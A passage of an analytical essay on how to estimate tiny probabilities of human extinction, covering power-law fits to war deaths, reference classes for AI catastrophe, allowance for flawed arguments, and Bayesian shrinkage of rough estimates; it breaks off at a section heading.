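There have been many small wars to extrapolate from, but we can't spot large ones in advance the way telescopes spot asteroids. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths. His curve gives any war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people, roughly everyone. Wars have broken out about once every two years, so the second figure implies a 0.015% chance a year of a war that deadly, or about 1.2% by 2100. The probability is so high because war deaths have a very heavy tail.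 In studies that fit power laws to them, wars at least ten times as deadly are typically only about four times as rare.

The researcher Stephen Clare started from Braumoeller's figures, allowed for the possibility that war has become less likely since 1945, and put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%, or 0.0124% a year. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, thought this was far too high. He calculated the share of the world population killed as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, then fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst 10% of years. He assumed that wars kill as many civilians as combatants. The median annual probability of extinction among the 100 best fits was 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16 trillion, about two billion times lower than Clare's estimate.

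Grilo's own results show where the gap comes from:

| What Grilo used | Annual probability that war causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Power law only | 0.0122% |
| Generalised Pareto distribution only | 0 |
| Median of the 10 best fits | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best fits | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Mean of the 100 best fits | 0.132% |

The generalised Pareto is a broader family of curves that includes the power law but can also bend down and stop at a maximum. By Grilo's measure, it explained 99.8% of the variation in the data, compared with 99.7% for the power law. The two curves nearly coincide over the range that wars have covered and separate only beyond it. The worst year in his data killed about 0.3% of humanity, so extinction would kill more than 300 times as large a share as any year used to fit the curves.

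Whether deaths are counted per year or per war matters much less. Clare objected to counting them per year because the years of a long war aren't independent. Grilo replied that deaths per war can mislead, since a century-long war could kill 8 billion people without causing extinction if births continued. But his power law for annual deaths gives almost exactly the figure Clare got from deaths per war.

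The estimate depends heavily on how many of the less severe years are included. In a follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years in a record of conflicts from 1400 to 2000. Fitting the worst half of all years again gives an extinction probability of about 0.01% a year. Fitting only the worst 32 years gives 9 × 10⁻¹² a year, because among years in which conflict killed more than about 0.1% of humanity, higher tolls quickly become very rare. Grilo trusts the second figure more because extinction lies at the far end of the tail, and he considers 32 data points enough.

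The 32 points probably aren't enough. The worst years cluster in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the points may come from a single war. That ranking also depends on Grilo's correction for missing records, which uses guesses by the scholar who compiled the data, who called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the worst years fall in the two world wars.

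Grilo has a good argument against the power law. Under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. The second is impossible, so at some point the probability of higher death tolls must fall faster than a power law predicts. He also calculated that a 0.0122% annual risk of extinction from war would require a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year to have about a 15% chance of killing everybody. He finds that much too high. Clare thought it high but not ludicrous, and conceded that his own estimate might be ten times too large.

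Clare didn't accept the alternative, though. He could not believe that a war of extinction would happen only once every 15 trillion years when the world has thousands of nuclear warheads and biotechnology is improving. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to using the median. He argued that if several curves fit about equally well and only one can be true, the probability of extinction is the average of the probabilities they give, weighted by how plausible each curve is, and that the heavy-tailed curves contribute most of that average. Grilo answered that one badly behaved curve can outweigh dozens of others in a plain average, and that medians have done better than means on a forecasting website.

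Greenblatt is right about the rule, though the curves don't deserve equal weight, as Grilo argues. Even so, Grilo's estimate holds only if the power law has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. A one-in-a-million chance would add 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the annual probability, nearly 2,000 times his whole estimate.

Greenblatt also proposed testing Grilo's method on deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. It would presumably give an absurdly low chance of an impact that kills a billion people, because hardly anyone has died that way. Astronomers know from other evidence that the chance is higher. Grilo replied that his method suits war more than asteroids, since the worst years of war come far closer to extinction than any recent impact has. That is fair, but a factor of 300 is still a long way to extrapolate from 200 years of data. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics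 of war for two decades, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

Clauset's verdict applies to Braumoeller's extrapolation as well as Grilo's. The war record fits an annual risk of zero and an annual risk of 0.1% about equally well. Humanity's survival can't distinguish between them, because at 0.132% a year humanity would still have had a 77% chance of surviving from 1816 to 2014. Survival can rule out only the most extreme fits. In Grilo's follow-up, one distribution in twenty gives an annual risk of about 5% or more, which would have given humanity a 1 in 30 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

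### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a reliable curve to them, and more data might not help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses terrorism to illustrate the problem. The death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years closely follow a power law, and extending it gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack ends humanity in the next 50 years. But the extrapolation goes seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. Titotal argues that a similar analysis of AI deaths would probably also give a very low number, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

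The alternative is to use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to estimate a frequency from. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. For each class he computed an ordinary average and a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few high figures. He weighted both by how relevant he thought each item was.

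| Reference class | What he counted | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species they drove extinct | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions caused (none), with a Jeffreys prior | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that an incident kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.14% |
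| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

He gave the most weight to the species, then to the other extinction threats. Overall, the two kinds of mean are about 4% and 0.03%, and different ways of combining the classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Most of that spread comes from judgement. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, so one could take 50% as the frequency. The other seven species of great ape have not wiped out any species, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, and counting all eight lowers the frequency to about 6%. Counting all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%. The fossil record doesn't determine whether superhuman AI belongs with humans in particular or with clever primates in general.

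The other classes also have problems. No invention has caused an extinction, so the figure for inventions depends almost entirely on the Jeffreys prior and on how many inventions count as threatening. The product class includes recalled cars and meat, and few recalls resemble a catastrophe.

Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's present resources AI might come to control. His reference classes for this included the share of land that humans use, the share of wealth that governments and companies hold, and forecasts of how much work AI will automate. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%, far above his figures for extinction. However, AI control of resources is a much broader outcome than extinction and could even leave people better off. He expects the probability of an existential catastrophe to fall between the two sets of figures.

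In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, an annual rate of about 2%. All were wars, famines or epidemics. The rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, so events that kill 10% should have an annual rate of 0.2%. Extrapolating to 100% would give 0.02%, close to what Braumoeller's power law implies for war alone. But this relationship already fails for smaller events, since it predicts an annual rate of 20% for those that kill 0.1% of humanity and Steinhardt found 8%.

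Steinhardt's study of why species die out is more useful for AI than the rates are. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans could do it because they reached places where animals had no defences against them, and because they ate so many different things that losing one prey species didn't hurt them. Steinhardt concludes that a newcomer is dangerous when its victims haven't adapted to it and it doesn't need them to spread. AI has some of the worrying features, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate. But it still depends on people for chips and electricity, so it doesn't yet meet the second condition.

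### Whether any class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and find that none bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it. They think past cases can give qualitative insights but not a probability reliable enough to justify government policy. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) similarly objects that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

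Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, thinks that forecasters can find similar cases even for events that look unique. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock applies the same reasoning to shocks such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these events are far less unusual than extinction from AI.

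They seem right about the difference. Some negotiations fail and others succeed, so a forecaster can count both. Humans have never gone extinct, so any reference class that includes extinctions has to be about something else, such as mammoths. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that people will play "reference-class tennis", with each side choosing the class that suits it. He answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That is useful, though more for clarifying a disagreement than for measuring the risk.

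The objection also applies to low estimates. If no past case bears on losing control of a superintelligent AI, nobody can cite a low base rate for it either.

A good test for any extrapolation, proposed by Narayanan and Kapoor, is how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. Asteroids pass because rocks 10 m and 10 km wide follow the same laws of motion, but wars only partly pass. Clare argues that machine guns, bombs and global trade made the world wars possible, and that newer weapons have changed the range of outcomes again. Grilo points out that weapons improved throughout the six centuries of his second record without a clear rise in the share of humanity killed. But no weapon before 1945 could plausibly have killed everyone, so most of that record describes wars that could not have ended in extinction.

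The test rules out estimating the risk from advanced AI using deaths caused by earlier machines. A commenter asked Grilo whether his method would also "prove" AI harmless if someone added up the people killed by cars and factory machines, noted how small a share of humanity they are, and extended the curve. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because advanced AI and cars belong in different categories. He thinks extinct species are the best comparison for AI, and that an annual extinction risk as low as his figure for war would make no sense for AI.

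## Why a tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it

Grilo estimated the chance of a war causing human extinction at 1 in 16 trillion a year. In a comment on *Can a war cause human extinction*, Stephen Clare said this was so small that "something must be going wrong". The estimate can't settle whether he was right, because any calculated probability depends on its method being correct. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the chance of a mistake makes little difference to ordinary probabilities, but for tiny ones it can matter far more than the calculated risk.

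### Adding the chance of a mistake

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for the report's argument being sound. The one in a billion is P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to worry needs P(X), which also covers the case where it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

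Give the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if it is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

That is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. The second term accounts for 99% of this total, so if the catastrophe happened, a flawed report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. Even if the report had said one in a trillion, or had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million.

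The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) draws the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Real election models have also been overconfident. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, tested a standard model on 10,778 contests for the US Congress. For each contest, the model gave a range that had a 99.99% chance of containing the result, so about one result should have fallen outside its range. Instead, 61 did, 12 of them in 1958. The model treated contests as independent, although national events affect many of them at once, and it made no allowance for big local surprises, such as a candidate who resigns after an indictment. A new model that allowed for both had only one such miss.

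Ord and colleagues had to rely on less direct evidence. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many errors never lead to a retraction. For arithmetic errors, they used hospital data, in which 1–2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose, and guessed that risk analysts might make a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations. Giving drugs in a hospital is very different from doing particle physics, and these rates show only that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't unusually pessimistic.

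### How this differs from an uncertain parameter

When scientists are unsure of a parameter in a calculation, such as an asteroid's speed, they can try a range of values and average the results. But the average is still only P(X|A), because it assumes that the rest of the argument is right.

In the 19th century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues trace the error to radioactive decay, a source of heat unknown at the time. More careful measurements of the parameters he used would not have revealed the error.

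They therefore divide an argument into three parts: its theory (T), the model that applies the theory to the case (M), and the calculations (C). All three have to hold:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

An argument that a catastrophe is improbable can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 3 in 1,000. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because its theory failed. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed because the designers left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

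Checking one part of an argument can leave the others unchecked. During the development of the first atomic bomb, a physicist asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check a calculation of whether a test would ignite the atmosphere. According to Hamming's account, quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the arithmetic seemed correct, but he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he had wanted only the arithmetic checked. A computer could now check the arithmetic almost perfectly, but that wouldn't make the formulas any more reliable.

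### The collider studies

The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people feared that collisions in them might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter, or a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

For the first collider, one influential study put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that if these produced dangerous matter, astronomers would see stars exploding more often. That argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the study's upper bound on the risk.

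The safety case did turn out to have a gap, because it made no allowance for the anthropic shadow. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. When they repaired the argument, however, they got their limit of 1 in a trillion, which is far lower than the original limit. This is a good example of experts overlooking a flaw, although correcting the flaw didn't reveal any greater danger.

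The main study for the Large Hadron Collider, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, has three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays could be harmless and those made by the collider dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Known physics suggests that black holes which can't evaporate couldn't do this either.
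3. If they could, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left to exist, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues approve of layering arguments this way, because a later argument can hold when an earlier one fails. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing have a 1 in a million chance of both failing. Arguments that share authors and background physics are not fully independent, so they are more likely to fail together.

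They still thought the study insufficient. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They considered it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a separate argument for it, and called for more work by people from several disciplines. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is only weak evidence that it was safe, because the same result would have been very probable even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

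Legal scholars took up the idea. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that courts should discount experts' assurances by the chance that the experts are wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) contrasts a remark by Mangano about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ with a chance of error of perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and says that most of the ceiling on the risk comes from the chance of error. That is correct for a ceiling, but an estimate also has to account for the chance of disaster if the experts are wrong, which may be very small.

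### What to believe if the argument fails

P(X|not A) is the hardest number in the formula to supply. It can't come from the failed argument, yet the result depends on it almost completely. In the one-in-a-billion example, with the chance of a flaw kept at 1 in 1,000, setting P(X|not A) at 1% makes the total about 1 in 100,000. At 1 in a million, the total is only 2 in a billion. At 1 in a trillion, the total is very slightly below the reported figure, so allowing for error doesn't always raise a low estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported figure is extremely low, practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher. That is usually true, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

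If an argument is flawed, the natural fallback is the prior, which is what a person would have believed without the argument. The prior needs some adjustment, though, because a flawed argument often has a true conclusion. The mathematician Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics, reportedly said that most of the new results were true although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When an assistant spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, only one could not be fixed. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* concludes that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right", but notes that other fields, such as psychology, have a much worse record.

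The estimates of P(not A) and P(X|not A) must therefore use the same definition of a flaw. If every slip counts, P(not A) can reasonably be large, but P(X|not A) must be small because most flaws are harmless. For example, 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, but these were largely mistakes in rounding and copying. It would be wrong to combine that 11% with the chance of disaster if the underlying physics were completely wrong. The 0.15% that Ord and colleagues thought too bold for the collider also looks less bold if most flaws in the safety case would have been harmless.

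### Why there is no general floor

The formula doesn't set a single minimum probability, such as 1%, for every disaster. The lowest total it allows is P(X|not A) × P(not A), which differs from one argument to the next. A universal minimum of 1% would also be incoherent, since a person could list 200 mutually exclusive ways for humanity to end, and their probabilities would add up to at least 200%. People correctly give a lottery ticket less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning because they know how the draw works.

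In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Grilo put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion. A commenter objected along the lines of Ord's paper, asking whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on independent topics and expect to be wrong only once. Grilo replied that the argument was too general. He said the human body is also complicated, yet the chance of a person naturally growing 10 metres tall is astronomically low.

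He is right about height. But the commenter answered that we have billions of people to measure and no nuclear wars, so forecasting one is more like estimating adult human height after seeing a few thousand monkeys and one human baby. Mechanics also gives an independent reason to rule out giants, because a person 10 metres tall would weigh nearly 200 times as much as an ordinary adult, on bones with only about 33 times the cross-section. That reason would still hold if the statistics of height were wrong, so P(X|not A), the probability of such a person if the statistical argument fails, is tiny as well.

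Grilo's nuclear estimate has no such support. He took the geometric mean of his figure for past wars and the product of three numbers: a 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear attack, a 4.22% chance that an attack leaves the world short of food, and a 1 in a million chance that the shortage causes extinction. He based the last number on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, and meant it to cover dangers he hadn't thought of. Another commenter pointed out that this lifespan describes species in general, not species running out of food. If there is a 1% chance that the last number should be 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes 5.5 in a billion to the annual risk, over 900 times Grilo's final estimate.

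Grilo also replied that a group of superforecasters had given an annual risk about 600,000 times as high as his, and that for them to be right, his model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the danger, which he found hard to believe. The commenter disagreed, giving the example of a program for generating random digits whose first 200 outputs are all zeros. The probability of this happening by chance is 10⁻²⁰⁰, but a bug is vastly more likely. When a model assigns almost no risk to something, nearly all the remaining risk will lie outside the model. The superforecasters could still be wrong, and Grilo can fairly say that extinction is less plausible if a model of war fails than a recession is if a model of the economy fails.

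*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, rejects the idea that unprecedented disasters deserve a minimum probability of 1% or 5%, on the grounds that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. Similarly, a large random network almost certainly has no route that visits every point exactly once if its density of links is below a certain threshold, and almost certainly has one if the density is above it.

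These examples are correct, but they assume that we know how the system works. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coins are two-headed, the probability of forty heads in a row is about one in a million, roughly a million times the figure for fair coins. The networks are even less reassuring, because the probability of a route is close to 0 or 1 depending on which side of the threshold the network is on, and we may not know which. If we think there is a 10% chance that the network is dense enough, the probability of a route is about 10%, however large the network is.

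From the New World considers a reply, which it attributes to the AI researcher Neel Nanda among others, that a person's reasoning about a large system is itself a small system and can fail. It answers that overturning well-supported patterns takes contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. That is a reasonable standard for abandoning a theory, but it is too strict for deciding whether a theory is reliable enough to justify a probability of one in a trillion. The standard election model had been used for decades, yet extreme surprises occurred about 60 times as often as it predicted.

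### The same correction for very high estimates

The formula applies equally to arguments that disaster is nearly certain. Take an estimate of 95%, the lower end of Yudkowsky's for AI. The arguments for such figures have several parts that could fail, so suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would be 5% if it were:

P(X) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

The estimate falls by 18 percentage points, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 5% to 23%. That is a big change for most decisions, but the odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of less than six, from 19:1 to about 3.3:1. In the first example, a much smaller doubt raised the odds a hundredfold.

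The next table applies the same two assumptions to several estimates. Each argument has a 1% chance of failing, and if it fails, the probability of catastrophe is 10%.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | After allowing for error | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | up by a factor of 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | up by a factor of 1 million |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | up by a factor of 11 |
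| 10% | 10% | none |
| 95% | 94.15% | down by a factor of 1.2 |
| 99.999999% | 99.1% | down by a factor of about 900,000 |

Tiny figures change by such large factors because the possibility of error adds roughly the same amount to all of them, here a tenth of a percentage point. That is a million times one in a billion but only a hundredth of 10%. Figures very close to 100% are fragile in the same way, because they imply a tiny chance of survival. Yampolskiy's upper figure of 99.999999% is nearly as fragile as one in a billion, while 95% is much less so.

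The fallback, meaning the probability assigned if the argument fails, also matters less for high estimates than for low ones. If the argument for a 95% risk has a 20% chance of failing, a sceptic who sets the fallback at 0.01% ends up at 76%, and a pessimist who sets it at 50% ends up at 86%. To get a much lower figure, the sceptic would have to doubt the argument more. For a calculated risk of one in a billion, the choice of fallback can change the answer by a factor of thousands, even if both sides agree that the argument is 99.9% likely to be sound.

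## Discounting a striking estimate according to how noisy it is

The formula for model error treats an argument as either sound or flawed. Many estimates of extinction risk are better described as rough, because they combine several guesses that may each be somewhat wrong. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to work out how far to shrink a rough estimate towards the prior. He was writing about donations rather than extinction, a difference that matters later.

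### Karnofsky's formula

GiveWell's post *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* sets out this idea and illustrates it with two restaurants, one with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the better bet, because three reviews are weak evidence. A beer-rating website dealt with the same problem by giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66, much as Laplace's rule adds virtual trials. With that formula, three five-star reviews produce a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

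An estimate of a charity's value doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of its likely error. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, which means that about two-thirds of the probability lies within s of m. The estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation t. Dario Amodei worked out for GiveWell what Bayes's rule implies:

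combined mean = (m/s² + x/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

combined variance = 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

The prior mean and the estimate each count in inverse proportion to their variance, which is the standard deviation squared. If the prior has standard deviation s and the estimate's error has standard deviation t, the estimate gets a weight of s²/(s² + t²). That weight is a half when t equals s, and a tenth when t is three times s.

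Karnofsky then took a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate X so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Its error is therefore X too, and the combined mean is:

(X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

This reaches a maximum of 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls towards 0. Past that point, we should believe a larger claim less, because its error grows with its size.

The result depends on how fast the error grows with the estimate. Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's follow-up post *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. For an estimate of X, he suggested an error of X/2 or the square root of X.

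| Estimate X | Combined mean if the error is X | If the error is X/2 | If the error is √X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

In the last column, larger claims never lose credibility. Karnofsky replied that the error has to grow in proportion to the estimate if every back-of-the-envelope calculation is equally likely to be worthless. That is plausible for such calculations, but an estimate can be high without being unusually rough. Averaging four independent estimates halves the error, so the column for X/2 also shows the effect of four that agree, each with an error of X. Averaging estimates that share data and assumptions reduces the error much less.

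Karnofsky applied his result to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. If X is the harm threatened, someone who thinks the threat is 99.99% likely to be empty might still value paying at 0.0001X, and the mugger can make X as large as he likes. By Karnofsky's formula, the value of paying is just under 1/X, so a bigger threat is a weaker reason to pay. Unlike X, a probability can't exceed 100%, but the mugging becomes relevant to extinction when people multiply a small probability by a vast number of future lives.

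### The optimiser's curse

Another reason to shrink high estimates is that people tend to notice the highest ones. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

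If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20, but that option's true value averages only 0.60. The formula gives the estimate a weight of one half here, so shrinking it exactly removes the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler call such corrections "disciplined skepticism".

Something similar may happen with dangers to humanity, since people have proposed many and the highest estimates attract the most attention. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing online, thinks someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it a probability of about 10%, and that understanding the threat better would lower the figure in about nine cases out of ten. Scientists can improve their understanding of climate change with tested models and evidence of the effects of past temperature changes. For misaligned AI they have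 had to rely mostly on analogies and abstract arguments, so the initial worry persists. Garfinkel suggests that the special concern about AI might mostly reflect how hard the risk is to analyse.

He doesn't conclude that the concern is irrational, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose perfect clarity would lower a 10% estimate to 1% in nine cases out of ten and raise it to 91% in the tenth. The average is still 10%, so a person can be right to say 10% today even though perfect clarity would probably make them less worried.

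### An illustration for extinction risk

Probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, so a normal distribution suits them better on a scale of log₁₀ odds. On this scale −4 means odds of 1 to 10,000, −1 means 1 to 10 (a probability of about 9%) and 0 means an even chance. As a purely illustrative case, take a prior centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 1, leaving aside whether strong claims deserve so low a start. Somebody then offers an argument that points to −1. If its error is 0.5, the combined centre is:

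(−4/1 − 1/0.25) ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.25) = −8/5 = −1.6

Here are the results for that error and two larger ones:

| Error of the argument | Weight on the argument | Combined log₁₀ odds | Probability at the centre | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | −1.6 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 50% | −2.5 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 20% | −3.4 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The same argument can therefore leave the estimated risk at a few per cent or a few hundredths of a per cent, depending on how rough the argument is.

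The last column gives the average because the combined result is a whole distribution, which can be read as uncertainty about the probability a much better analysis would give. The average is then the figure to use, as with Greenblatt's curves for war deaths. For someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 1%, it is about 0.5%, whereas the midpoint on a log scale is 0.1%. Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) likewise points out that averaging the logarithms of a donation's possible values and then converting back gives too low a result. In the noisiest case above, the average is more than seven times the central figure. The prior itself is centred on 1 in 10,000 but has an average probability of about 1 in 780. For the average to be 1 in 10,000 with this much spread, the prior has to be centred at about −5.1.

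### How much the prior's spread and shape matter

The prior's standard deviation of 1 was a guess. With the argument's error held at 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the central result 0.04%, and a standard deviation of 2 makes it 2.5%. That range is as wide as the table's, even though the argument hasn't changed. We can't measure the right spread, because nobody has a collection of extinction threats with known true probabilities. Even the beer website had no formal justification for adding ten reviews rather than one or a hundred, and its rankings changed dramatically when it altered the number.

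Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that this makes the Bayesian remedy unworkable in most cases where people want it. The remedy suits an organisation with long records of its estimates and the actual outcomes. Without such records, the analyst says, a prior is just a hunch. Karnofsky admitted that his own prior was intuitive and said that formalising it could make it less accurate. The analyst finds this odd, since anyone able to describe a prior distribution could do the calculation.

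The criticism is a good reason not to trust the second digit of a shrunken estimate, but it doesn't justify taking the original estimate literally. That amounts to using a prior with unlimited spread, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. GiveWell's later solution, described in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, is mostly to adjust the key inputs sceptically instead of taking the data at face value.

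The shape of the prior also matters. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives almost no probability to values far from the centre. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on GiveWell's follow-up post, observed that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A normal prior gives a charity less than a one in a hundred billion chance of being more than seven standard deviations above the median. Someone who held that prior would have to dismiss the success of smallpox vaccination as an error or a hoax, however good the records were.

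Suppose the prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, instead of a normal distribution with the same centre and the same middle half. The central results for errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 then become about 6%, 1.3% and 0.08%. The fatter tail makes a large difference when the argument is fairly precise and much less when it is very rough, which fits Karnofsky's claim that an almost uninformative estimate should barely change a person's view, whatever the shape of the prior.

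The Cauchy prior isn't very sceptical, though. Before any argument, it gives a 7% chance that the right odds are above 1 to 10, compared with 0.13% for the normal prior. Choosing between the two priors settles much of the disagreement. A precise argument for an estimate far from the prior is also a reason to reconsider the prior. When Karnofsky published a chart with a prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that they couldn't both be right. The formula gives 5, which is extremely improbable under either the prior or the estimate.

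### What the reply on LessWrong concedes

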